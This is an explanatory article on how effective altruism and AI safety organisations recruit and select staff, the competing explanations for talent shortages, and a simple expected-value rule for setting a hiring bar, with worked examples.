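# Hiring and choosing people in effective altruism and AI safety organisations

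## The organisations, the jobs and the route into them

Effective altruism is a movement and a field of research whose members look for the ways to help others most with a given amount of money or effort, then try to act on what they find. It has produced charities, foundations, research institutes and careers services. Many of these now work on the safety of artificial intelligence, alongside universities, companies and government bodies that have little to do with the movement. For most openings, these organisations get far more applicants than they can hire, so they spend a good deal of time choosing people.

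The movement's introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, gives four principles. Scope sensitivity means letting large differences in how much good actions do guide the choice between them. Impartiality means giving nobody extra weight for being nearby or similar to oneself. A "scout mindset" means trying to see what is true and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. The fourth principle is to accept that time and money spent on one thing cannot go to another. According to *Find the best ways to help others*, tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply these ideas in some form, and over 11,000 have pledged a tenth of their income to charity.

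Followers call the problems they work on "cause areas", and they favour problems that are large, neglected and open to progress. One is global health, where GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets save a child's life for about $5,500 on average. Others are the treatment of farmed animals, the prevention of pandemics and the risks from advanced AI. Followers disagree about which matters most.

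AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems under human control and prevent their catastrophic misuse. It shares people and money with effective altruism. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most early employees of the AI company Anthropic came from the AI safety community, and many also from effective altruism. The largest funder of AI safety, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is a foundation inspired by effective altruism that also funds work on global health and farm animals. But the two communities only partly overlap. The European AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute employ dozens of people on AI safety, and a civil servant at either can do the job well without any interest in effective altruism's other causes, such as malaria prevention.

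### Employers and roles

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put technical AI safety at about 600 full-time staff and policy, governance and advocacy at about 500. More than fifty of the roughly seventy technical groups it listed had ten people or fewer. The count is probably low because it covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. A member of one listed group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, also replied that it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. In October 2026 Dewi Erwan of BlueDot, which runs online courses on AI safety, spoke of two to three thousand people working full time on making AI go well. For comparison, Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 staff.

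Independent research groups such as Redwood Research and METR study how to control AI models and measure what they can do. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and other think tanks work on policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety teams. Community organisations recruit and advise people. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists two of these, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs community programmes and events, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. It also lists Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator that researches ideas for new charities and helps founders start them. Funders supply money to all of these organisations.

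Researchers hold the best-known jobs. In late 2025 the research fellowship MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found two kinds of technical safety job at the leading AI companies. Research staff test new ideas, and implementation staff build the ones that work into products. Implementation staff have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Their work requires years of software engineering experience, and the companies fill these jobs mostly from their own engineers.

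A research manager supports researchers without leading the science. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week, help with research strategy, clear obstacles and coordinate projects. A good research manager doesn't need to be a great researcher, as Weronika Zurek points out in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what people in the field have written about hiring over roughly the past three years.

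Policy specialists need to know how a government works in practice, including which agency can do what, when a proposal has a chance, and how to deal with people who disagree. They write memos and explain technical questions to officials. Many of these jobs must be done in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance, or a law or policy degree, which shrinks the pool of candidates before anyone is assessed.

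The field calls people who run organisations and programmes "generalists". Some work in operations, handling contracts, payroll, recruitment and events. Others work in fieldbuilding, where they run fellowships, advise people on careers or advise donors. Zurek says that employers can hire from any industry for "hard" operations such as finance and law, but that "soft" operations such as programme management usually require someone who already knows the field. Fieldbuilders need that knowledge most, because they decide whom to train and for what.

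Grantmakers investigate proposals and recommend which to fund. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that there are only 30 to 60 of them in AI safety worldwide. The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists about $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving in 2026, with 70 people on AI safety, and $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, with 13 people. That is roughly $14 million per person at Coefficient Giving and $27 million at Longview, though the 70 presumably include people who do not investigate grants.

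New organisations often start with help from an incubator such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab or Halcyon Futures. Zurek argues that incubators and funders want evidence that a founder is credible, which usually comes from a research career, so people whose strength is management may drop out before anyone considers them as founders.

### From a course to a job

Ruth, an imagined software engineer, is 27 and has read enough about AI to worry. She might start in a university reading group, or apply for BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course spread over six days or six weeks. Participants discuss the reading with an expert on video calls, in groups of about eight. BlueDot's staff decide whether she gets a place, and she loses little if they turn her down. During the course BlueDot also looks for promising participants, though Ruth may never learn this. It introduces them to hiring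 managers and the people who run fellowships, and gives some of them small grants.

Her next step could be a bootcamp. ML4Good (2026) runs nine-day camps for about 20 people and looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. The course therefore counts in her favour, even though its entry requirements are modest.

The next step is a fellowship, a temporary, mentored and usually funded place that often leads to a job. Fellowships are the default way into AI safety research, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. At MATS, one of the largest, applications for winter 2027 closed in early September 2026. Ruth would have given her background, two referees and two long written answers, and sat a 20-minute reasoning test. Applicants to the experimental track who passed that stage took one or two standardised assessments, of research judgement and of technical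 skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours. MATS's own staff run these first stages. Its *Program Talent Manager* creates the work tests (short tasks resembling the job) and guides mentors through choosing their fellows, according to the job advertisement.

From October the mentors, who are researchers at places such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind, take over the decision. They read the applications to their own projects, often add an interview or another work test, and rank the people they want. Ruth also ranks the projects, and a matching process combines the two sets of rankings. If she is offered a place, she gets a stipend of $19,200, free housing, $24,000 worth of computing and 10 to 12 weeks of supervised research. Her mentor spends at least an hour a week on her and fills a place that could have gone to someone else.

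MATS selects again at the end of the programme, when fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In recent cohorts, about 80% of applicants got one. Ruth then looks for a job at a research group, where a hiring manager decides whether to take her. MATS found in its interviews that hiring managers give the most weight to having worked with the candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. They give little weight to general academic references ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). The mentor who picked Ruth in October therefore strongly influences whether anyone hires her the following year. The employer risks its senior researchers' time, because they would have to supervise her if she turned out to need it.

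The routes into other roles differ. GovAI runs three-month fellowships in two tracks. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* suits future policy researchers, while *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is open to people from communications, operations, events and fundraising. Places like those on the Applied Track are scarce, and Zurek thinks a generalist's best hope of a first job is through personal connections. Grantmakers sometimes start without these earlier steps. Hazell describes his post at Coefficient Giving as his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school.

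### Two kinds of mistake

At each of these points, the person choosing can make two kinds of error. A false positive is selecting someone who turns out to be unsuited to the role or harmful in it. A false negative is rejecting someone who would have done the job well, or better than whoever was chosen. How often each happens depends on the test and on the base rate, which is the share of all applicants who are suited to the role.

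Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 10 of them are suited to it. All 100 take a test, and 7 of the 10 suited people pass, along with 9 of the other 90.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited | 7 | 3 (false negatives) | 10 |
| Not suited | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The test passes 70% of suited applicants and rejects 90% of unsuited ones. But only 10 of the 100 applicants are suited, so it passes 7 suited people and 9 unsuited ones, and rejects 3 suited people. Only 44% of those who pass are suited, because the base rate is so low. If 30 of the 100 applicants had been suited, the same test would have passed 21 suited people and 7 unsuited ones, and 75% of those who passed would have been suited. An employer can therefore get better results from the same test by attracting a higher share of suited applicants.

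The hiring bar is the level of evidence or score a candidate must reach to advance or get the job. Raising it on the same test removes some of the 9 unsuited candidates who pass, and usually some of the 7 suited ones too. Lowering it lets in some of the 3 suited candidates who were rejected, along with more of the 81 unsuited ones. Only a more accurate test reduces both kinds of mistake. Accuracy is usually measured by predictive validity, the correlation between a selection score and later performance in the role. It is 0 when the score carries no information about performance and 1 when performance rises exactly in line with the score. In the table, the correlation between passing and being suited is about 0.49. This is respectable, since even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later performance, as Zurek notes.

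Real hiring is more complicated than the table. Suitability comes in degrees, and most employers use several tests in a row. Often there is only one opening, so at least nine of the ten suited people do not get the job, however good the test is. The employer then has to worry about whether the person it hired was one of the ten, and how far that person falls short of the best of them.

### Why selection gets so much attention

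All employers make hiring mistakes, but these do more harm in this field, partly because the teams are small. In a team of eight, one poor hire may take up much of the time of the only person able to supervise anyone. The hiring managers MATS interviewed said they select so strictly because a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, so they look for people who need hardly any. People disagree about whether the field is short of people or of the capacity to take them on.

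There are also few employers. A researcher who wants to work on controlling AI models has perhaps a dozen places to apply, whereas an accountant turned down by one firm has hundreds of others. The people who run these few organisations know one another and mentor for the same fellowships, so one group's opinion of a candidate can spread to the others, whether or not it is right.

The employers also have broadly the same goal. If a safety group turns down a capable person who then returns to an ordinary software job, that is a loss to the group, which wants safety work done even if someone else does it, whereas a bank loses nothing when a candidate it rejected gives up banking. Because of the common goal, employers also judge value alignment, meaning how far a person shares the organisation's aims and its way of setting priorities. (The phrase has a separate technical meaning for AI systems.)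 Zurek writes that the candidates available for senior operations jobs are mostly either junior people who share the mission or experienced people who do not.

Some of the jobs also give people unusual power for their seniority. Policy staff spend much of their time explaining technical questions to officials who often cannot check the answers. Grantmakers direct sums that would pass through several committees elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation took 12 days from the first conversation to approve one grant of $10 million to help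 set up an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

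## Working out what is in short supply

In February 2019 a pseudonymous writer posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer had applied for 20 positions in twelve months, most of them in research, grantmaking or running organisations, and had received no offers. The applications took about 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and including the time spent searching for openings would have roughly doubled that. The writer was paid for only four of the 20 applications. During the same period, organisations in the movement kept saying they needed talented people.

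The applicant had ranked 16th of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Stronger evidence of ability is that five of the applications seem to have reached the last stage, including a two-day trial to become chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill. An employer that invites someone to a final trial presumably thinks they could do the job. If each of those five jobs had four equally good finalists, a candidate would miss out on all five about 24% of the time by chance alone. Some of the other applications also failed for reasons unrelated to suitability, since one employer decided to hire nobody and the applicant dropped out of three processes.

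A reader replied with a log of their own applications in 2018, which took at least 101 hours. One led to an offer from the Research Scholars Programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had rejected the first applicant after two work tests and 50 hours. Neither person had applied for jobs in global health or animal welfare, and the first applicant warned that those jobs might be different.

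### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is a talent constraint, meaning that a lack of suitable people, rather than a lack of money, limits what the field can do. On this view, employers need abilities that few applicants have, and a medical degree and eight papers don't demonstrate them.

*EA is vetting-constrained*, an anonymous forum post of March 2019, suggested another shortage, of capacity to vet new projects. The movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of capable people, and the author estimated that 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ them. Grantmakers might have held back because they thought these organisations too weak, or because they had no time to judge them and gave to established groups as the safe choice. The author thought both were happening, but had two cases that pointed to a lack of time and expertise. One funder invited a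 startup to interview, then admitted that it lacked the knowledge to evaluate such projects and so relied on references. Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays.

This is a vetting constraint, meaning that the limit is the capacity to assess people and projects. It could indirectly explain the applicant's year, because an organisation that never gets funded won't advertise jobs.

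Several grantmakers disagreed with the diagnosis in the comments. A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported community-building projects, had just run the fund's first open round. It drew far fewer applications than expected, and the manager had more than enough time to assess them. The fund supported about a quarter. The manager was reasonably confident that about half fell short, and a closer look at the borderline quarter confirmed the first impression. The manager thought the fund lacked mentoring and active outreach. A year later it was still getting only about 12 applications per cycle.

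A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought that calling vetting the bottleneck was nearly right but too narrow. In their view, funders had already made the easy grants, and each remaining one took more work. Often someone had a vague idea and needed help to sharpen it, plan the project and find a team. The grantmaker suspected that lowering the bar for funding would do harm, but could not easily explain why. Another respondent thought the bottleneck was the time of senior experts, whom funders have to consult on any ambitious proposal, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. A sceptic pointed out that venture capitalists are rarely leading experts in what they fund, and judge largely by the strength of the team.

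The Meta Fund's figures are the only real counts in this exchange. If closer scrutiny never changes a decision, a fund probably doesn't need more of it. But the Meta Fund was small, and the same person made both judgements, so the second was hardly independent.

Other posts from those weeks described "network constraints". Suitable people and employers may not know each other, or may have nobody in common who could vouch for the candidate. The startup whose funder fell back on references had this problem. A network constraint is hard to separate from a vetting constraint in practice, because an employer that could easily assess strangers would not need anyone to vouch for them.

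The remaining explanation is a lack of managers. An organisation can have money and candidates it believes in, but nobody with time to supervise them. People mentioned this mostly in passing in 2019, but by 2025 it had become the main explanation for why technical AI safety groups turned people away.

### Too few supervisors

The fullest account comes from 23 interviews that John Teichman conducted for MATS Research in late 2025, at AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and few of the interviews concerned policy. Teichman's report summarises impressions and gives almost no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether three people or twenty held a given view. MATS also has a stake in the results because it depends on donations to train junior researchers, though the finding that employers cannot absorb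 juniors runs against that interest.

A shortage of senior supervisors makes employers selective even when they have plenty of able juniors to choose from. Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision. A junior needs five of those hours and does half as much useful work as an independent researcher, who needs one. The junior may be worth their salary, but the independent researcher produces ten times as much per hour of supervision, and the senior researcher has time to supervise ten such people or only two juniors. The group may therefore do better to leave a place empty until someone more independent applies, even if the junior is well suited to research.

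By contrast, some of the larger organisations had supervisors with room for more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

Teichman also heard that AI was taking over work that juniors used to do, with some teams handing whole software features to AI agents. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed, while juniors tended to accept it and leave others to rewrite it. The interviewees expected demand for juniors to carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. In late 2025 they still mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", people who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. Most of the technical organisations expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years.

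These are employers' forecasts, and it is unknown how accurate such forecasts have been. When a reader asked how MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman replied that the team had not formally assessed it. The forecasts are still a reason for an employer to check, before opening a junior post, what the new hire will do once agents handle the routine coding and who will have time to teach them the rest of the work.

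### Role by role

Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers more kinds of job. It draws on posts and documents she collected in late April 2026, five interviews with senior operations staff, and conversations with people in other roles.

In technical research, Zurek expects fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. That is several times the roughly 600 technical staff counted in 2025, even allowing for an undercount. The shortage is among senior researchers and research managers. Information security is also short of people. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board called for security skills, and very few programmes teach them.

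The field has about 15 to 20 policy fellowships, which Zurek guesses produce a few hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these fellowships had plenty of applications but left places empty, which might mean that many applicants lacked the basic requirements or, equally, that the selection was poor. Zurek is least certain about policy, because the most thorough public account of what policy employers want dates from 2023. Newer, unpublished data suggests that they want experienced political operators and people who combine technical and policy knowledge.

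Generalist openings often attract hundreds of applicants, but almost none meet the employer's expectations. Senior operations people seem especially scarce, and a group without a head of operations may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise hire.

Zurek wrote that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety, except perhaps effective altruism's own community builders. A reader found this astounding, since environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and suggested that employers were looking in the wrong places. Zurek replied that such people exist but are hard to reach because they share no job title or community. If so, the shortage is at least partly a lack of connections between employers and experienced organisers.

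There is less evidence about leaders and founders. Zurek suspects that leaders are scarce, but notes that a shortage can go unnoticed when a researcher takes over an organisation out of duty. She found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, and knew of no incubator that had published a complaint about a shortage.

Zurek says in her review that she found almost nothing public on hiring at policy organisations or at funders other than Coefficient Giving, and no reliable count of how many people worked in the field in 2026. She had been in AI safety for four months and relied heavily on posts by MATS and by Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Her conclusion that supervisors are scarce draws on Teichman's interviews, so it adds little independent support to those interviews, though she mentions that BlueDot's research reached the same result.

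### Grantmakers and the new money

The most insistent appeals of 2026 were for grantmakers. Julian Hazell roughly estimated that AI safety had 30 to 60 of them worldwide, and nobody seems to think the true number is in the hundreds. In May, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without the extra hire, he added, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The foundation routinely hired fewer people than planned, and it had extended the deadline for the round then open because too few people had applied.

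Many readers were unconvinced. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker for another funder, named five organisations that could use an extra $10 million well, and wondered why more staff were needed to give it to them. Muehlhauser replied that groups like these can have funding gaps because they want a wider range of funders, because they could spend more only on things below the foundation's bar, or because they are waiting for staff to review them. On Muehlhauser's own team, new hires would mostly work out what the field lacks and recruit founders to supply it, which takes much longer than judging applications.

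Another reader calculated that with about 50 grantmakers and 1,400 people working full time on AI safety, there are 28 people per grantmaker. Many of those people work at companies or in government and need no grant, so the reader did not think this sounded like an emergency. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that the comparison should be with the number of people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them, which nobody has counted.

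Someone also asked why the foundation did not offer the job to the runner-up. Muehlhauser said it sometimes does, but often too few candidates meet its standard, which it keeps high partly because its managers' time is scarce. It has hired people straight from university who did well. But it can take only so many before it needs more experienced managers, and a reader suggested hiring those managers first.

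The foundation received more than 1,500 applications, according to its rejection email, which another reader later posted. The round included senior generalists and people working on other catastrophic risks. An employer can thus worry in May about getting too few applications, receive 1,500, and still not find enough of the people it wants. Alexander no longer urges suitable friends to answer appeals like this, because he has seen too many people put in the effort to apply and then hear that they were not what the employer meant.

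The shortage may be of good projects rather than grantmakers. If a funder has plenty of money but few strong proposals, more staff will help only if they can get good projects started. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants when the foundation was still called Open Philanthropy, reported that difficulty in hiring had held back his team's grants, but that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. More funders should run that check, because it gives some idea of what extra staff would find.

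80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, however, quotes Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, on two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other offers in hand. A slower decision would probably have lost both the researchers and the organisation they went on to start. 80,000 Hours, a careers service, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, where the guide's author used to work.

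Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 made this more pressing. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but at Muehlhauser's rate of $30 million to $100 million per new grantmaker, each extra $1 billion a year would require 10 to 33 more grantmakers. 80,000 Hours expects the field to need dozens more even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level.

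Some proposals would make better use of existing grantmaking capacity. Lightcone Commons is a platform that lets donors defer to a shared group of evaluators. *What's wrong with grantmaking* suggests judging project ideas separately from the people who might carry them out, so that an applicant need not be good at both devising projects and running them. Making grants quickly also has risks, and Young (2026) worries in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* that the field is returning to the freewheeling grants of 2022.

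The money might also shrink again. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and, if anything, would have guessed higher. An employer that hires in expectation of the new donors' money might therefore prefer to make some posts fixed-term, at least until the donors can sell their shares.

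### The case that people are plentiful

Siobhan Ball, writing as an applicant, reached the opposite view in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025). Ball had applied for about 25 roles across several causes since January. Every role had attracted hundreds of candidates, and one more than 1,200, so Ball concluded that the supply of candidates far exceeded demand. Ball argued that most of the jobs were ordinary ones, in areas such as communications and fundraising, which many applicants could do well enough. Employers should therefore, in Ball's view, pick from shared lists of known candidates and skip the long public hiring rounds. Another forum user, with three doctorates, had applied for almost 50 positions at 30 organisations without success.

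Several people who hire replied. A recruiter at 80,000 Hours had run five rounds that each drew between 91 and 137 applicants, so not every round draws hundreds. Another commenter guessed that at least 800 of the 1,200 applications were automated or careless, but Ball thought enough good people would be left anyway.

The better reply was about skills. One commenter knew tens or hundreds of people worth hiring as researchers, but very few who could develop a research strategy and carry it out on their own. In a 2024 survey, the movement's leaders ranked management, leadership and strategy among the most wanted skills, and generalist research, forecasting and software development among the least. Ball put little weight on the survey because few people had answered it. Still, its ranking fits what Teichman heard from technical employers a year later.

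Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work in animal welfare, published about 3,000 jobs between 2021 and 2024 and classed about 380 of them as high-impact. Employers reposted 18% of the high-impact jobs (about 68) and 2.5% of the rest (about 66).

The gap is large, but the classification exaggerates it. To count as high-impact, a job had to be at an organisation funded by Open Philanthropy or the EA Animal Welfare Fund and require a skill that employers had reported as scarce, so the group consists partly of jobs already known to be hard to fill. Employers may also repost a job because they have enough funding to wait for a better candidate, or because a new hire left. The figures do show that most jobs are filled the first time, and that the difficulty is concentrated in a small share of them.

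The organisation's representative conceded much of Ball's case, saying that there were no longer enough high-impact jobs for all the talented people in animal advocacy and that the group had begun to point them towards policy work and donating as well. Much of the remaining disagreement arises because Ball was counting people who could do a job competently, while employers were counting people they would choose to hire. Whether it is worth waiting for someone in the second group depends on how much more valuable a first choice is than a competent alternative.

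### Telling one shortage from another

Something other than people may be in short supply. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, spent months looking for what would limit its growth if donations rose. One limit was the supply of mobile phones, which recipients need to get the money, so the charity found investment to increase it.

An employer can check its own hiring in the same way, mostly using records from its last round. The signs below are inferences from the cases in this section, and more than one row may apply.

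| What is short | What the employer would observe | Where to set the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people | Few applicants clear the bar, even when two assessors mark them carefully and agree. Wider advertising brings no improvement, and similar employers also fail to fill the role. | Keep it for skills the job cannot do without. Drop the other requirements, pay more or train someone. |
| Time to assess | Assessors spend minutes on each application, disagree with one another or decide late. People they rejected do well elsewhere. | Do not raise it just to shrink the pile. Improve the assessment first. |
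| Connections | Good candidates appear once someone searches outside the usual circles. Strangers with strong work fail because no trusted person knows them. | Keep the standard, but accept other proof of it, such as a work test. |
| Managers | Candidates have the skills, but funded posts stay empty. Recent hires wait weeks for feedback. | Ask for more independence in junior posts, or hire a manager first and then ask for less. |
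| Funded posts | Several finalists could do the job, and the employer would take them all if it had the money. | It will be high whatever the employer does. Decide quickly between close finalists and recommend the others elsewhere. |

The 2019 applicant's five final rounds look most like the last row. The first shortage to rule out is time to assess, because careless assessment can make suitable people look scarce. Suppose a group received 300 applications for two posts and found only one person it wanted. Before concluding that good researchers are rare, it could have a second assessor mark 30 of the rejected applications without seeing the first marks. If that assessor would have advanced ten of them, the group doesn't yet know whether good researchers are rare. If the assessor would have advanced none, scarcity becomes more likely, though both assessors could have made the same mistake.

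A shortage of managers is harder to tell apart from a shortage of suitable candidates, because having too few managers raises the hiring bar. Coefficient Giving sees too few candidates above its bar, but the bar is high partly because its managers are busy, so the number who clear it doesn't show which is scarce. An employer can instead review the candidates who narrowly missed and ask which it would have hired if one more manager had been free. If there are several, the next post to advertise is for a manager.

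## Setting the bar: what each kind of mistake costs

An employer can't be certain that a candidate will do the job well, so it has to decide how sure it needs to be before making an offer. That depends on how much it would gain from a good hire and lose from a bad one.

Call the gain B and the loss C, and measure both against leaving the post empty. B is the value of the work a good hire does, less the salary and the supervision. C includes the salary and supervision that go to someone who achieves little, any damage that person does, and the cost of replacing them. If a candidate has a probability p of turning out well, hiring them gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worth pB − (1 − p)C. The employer comes out ahead when

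p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the hiring bar, expressed as a probability. It depends only on the ratio of C to B, so an employer can use the rule without putting a money value on either.

### Three jobs and their bars

A bad programme manager for a fellowship wastes about as much of everyone's time as a good one would have saved by running the next cohort well. C is then about equal to B, so the bar is about 0.5.

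A small charity might want to hire a finance lead even though its outside accountant keeps the books adequately. An excellent hire would improve only a little on the accountant, while a careless one could lose the charity a grant by misreporting how it was spent. If the harm from a bad hire (C) is nine times the benefit from a good one (B), the bar is a 90% chance of success. If the best candidate has only an 80% chance of succeeding, the charity should keep the accountant.

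A three-month paid placement for a researcher with an unusual idea has a much lower bar. The placement ends automatically, so the employer loses a stipend and some supervision time if it fails, but a success could open up a new line of research. If C is a quarter of B, the bar is 0.2, and the employer should expect many of its placements to fail. C would be higher at the technical groups that MATS interviewed, where supervisors have few hours to spare.

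The bar also determines how much testing is worthwhile. In the earlier imagined example, 7 of 10 suited applicants and 9 of 90 unsuited ones passed a test, so someone who passed had a 44% chance of being suited. Suppose these 16 people sit a second test that is equally accurate and whose errors are unrelated to the first test's. On average, 4.9 of the 7 suited people and 0.9 of the 9 unsuited ones pass, so someone who passes both tests has an 84% chance of being suited. Someone who passes the first and fails the second still has a 21% chance of being suited.

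| Job | Bar | Passed one test (44%) | Passed both (84%) | Failed the second (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research placement | 20% | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| Programme manager | 50% | Don't hire | Hire | Don't hire |
| Finance lead | 90% | Don't hire | Don't hire | Don't hire |

The second test is useless for the placement. Even people who fail it clear the bar, so an employer with enough places should take them anyway. For the programme manager, an employer with room for everyone would lose 2B on average by hiring all 16, but gain 4B by hiring only those who pass both tests. The charity looking for a finance lead would need a third test. Passing all three raises the chance that a candidate is suited to 97%, but only 3.4 of the original 10 suited people remain. Real tests tend to share weaknesses (two written tasks may both favour quick writers), so a second or third one adds less than this.

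Unless C is far larger than B, an employer that follows the rule will make some bad hires. Coefficient Giving aimed to hire about 70 people in 2026, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). If each had an 85% chance of working out, about ten would not work out. If all 70 did, the foundation's bar would probably have been too high.

### One vacancy, several good candidates

An employer with one post to fill has to choose among the people who clear the bar. Suppose B equals C, and the two finalists have an 80% and a 70% chance of working out. Hiring the stronger one is worth 0.6B on average, and hiring the weaker one 0.4B. If the employer misranks them and hires the weaker one, it loses 0.2B. If it wrongly decides that neither is good enough and leaves the post empty, it loses 0.6B. So a false negative does much more harm when the post stays empty than when someone nearly as good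 gets the job.

The employer may also be able to advertise again. If it expects another round to be worth 0.5B after costs, it should pass over a candidate with a 70% chance, even though that candidate is better than an empty post. This raises the bar from 0.5 to 0.75. An employer that is too hopeful about its next round risks leaving posts empty for too long.

Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when a strong candidate turns down an offer from Coefficient Giving's AI teams, the foundation often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one. The same must be true when it wrongly rejects a strong candidate, so each false negative loses the whole of B. For a grantmaker, B is the benefit of making $30 million or more in grants a year sooner, plus any projects that would have started only with the grantmaker's help.

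### When the rejected person leaves the field

A hiring mistake that barely harms one employer can do great harm to the field. Suppose Ruth, the imagined software engineer, is now a finalist for a research post, along with Omar. She would do 100 units of useful safety work a year in the post, and he would do 95. Omar has an offer from another safety group, where he would do 80. Ruth has no other offer and would otherwise go back to ordinary software.

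| Who gets the post | Work done in the post | Safety work by the other finalist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Omar | 95 | 0 | 95 |

If the group picks Omar by mistake, it loses 5 units, which it would hardly notice, but the field loses 85. If Ruth had the other offer instead, the field would do better with Omar in the post, even though he is the weaker candidate, because it would get 175 units (95 from Omar and 80 from Ruth) rather than 100 from Ruth alone. A group that cares about the field could therefore ask close finalists what they would do if they weren't hired, though candidates would soon work out which answer helps them.

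The field also loses more people when its employers make the same mistakes. Suppose a suitable person applies to five groups, and each rejects suitable people 30% of the time. If the groups' mistakes are unrelated, all five will reject this person about one time in 400. If they all rely entirely on the same former mentor's opinion, all five will reject this person 30% of the time. AI safety is presumably somewhere in between, since its employers run their own tests but share referees. Weronika Zurek warns in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the field may be losing many of its most promising candidates for fairly random reasons, and notes that many research fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. When a place stays empty, nobody else benefits from the rejection of a suitable applicant.

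### Which mistake to fear more

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) openly preferred missing a good candidate to making a bad hire. Its recruiting manager, Anya Hunt, acknowledged that the long hiring process could lose a great candidate to a competing offer. She thought this was generally better than taking a risk on someone before the foundation had the right information, because bringing in new staff is costly for both the foundation and the new hire.

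When the employer knows very little about a candidate, the rule supports her argument whichever mistake is worse. If 10% of applicants are suited to the job and the employer knows nothing else about a candidate, hiring them makes sense only if C is less than a ninth of B. Her argument is weaker late in a hiring round. A finalist who has a 75% chance of working out and must answer another employer by Friday is worth hiring for any post where C is less than three times B.

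A recruiter at CEA has argued that the movement's employers reject too many good people. An organisation that wants staff who know effective altruism has far fewer candidates to choose from than a bank does, and if the best candidate would achieve much more than a typical one, rejecting them is a serious loss. The recruiter thought that employers often tested for something only loosely related to the job, or demanded excellence where a basic level would do. When a reader remarked that hiring the wrong person is still worse than rejecting the right one, the recruiter fully agreed and had taken it for granted.

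These positions are compatible. An employer can set a high bar because it believes C is larger than B, and still reject suitable people because its test is bad. A better test would reject fewer of them without letting in more unsuitable people.

Few people have put numbers on C. In the discussion of *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, the representative of Animal Advocacy Careers said a wrong hire can cost three to five times as much as a hiring round. Siobhan Ball, who wanted employers to skip most public rounds, thought this described a catastrophe rather than an ordinary bad hire, and said the savings from a few cheap hires would cover an occasional one.

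On those figures, skipping the round saves money unless it raises the chance of a bad hire by at least 20 to 33 percentage points. But that calculation leaves out the work a good hire would have done. If that work is worth ten hiring rounds, an increase of about 7 points cancels the saving. Another commenter guessed that even a slightly poor choice takes up more than 60 hours of managers' and colleagues' time a year, and that a few cases are much worse.

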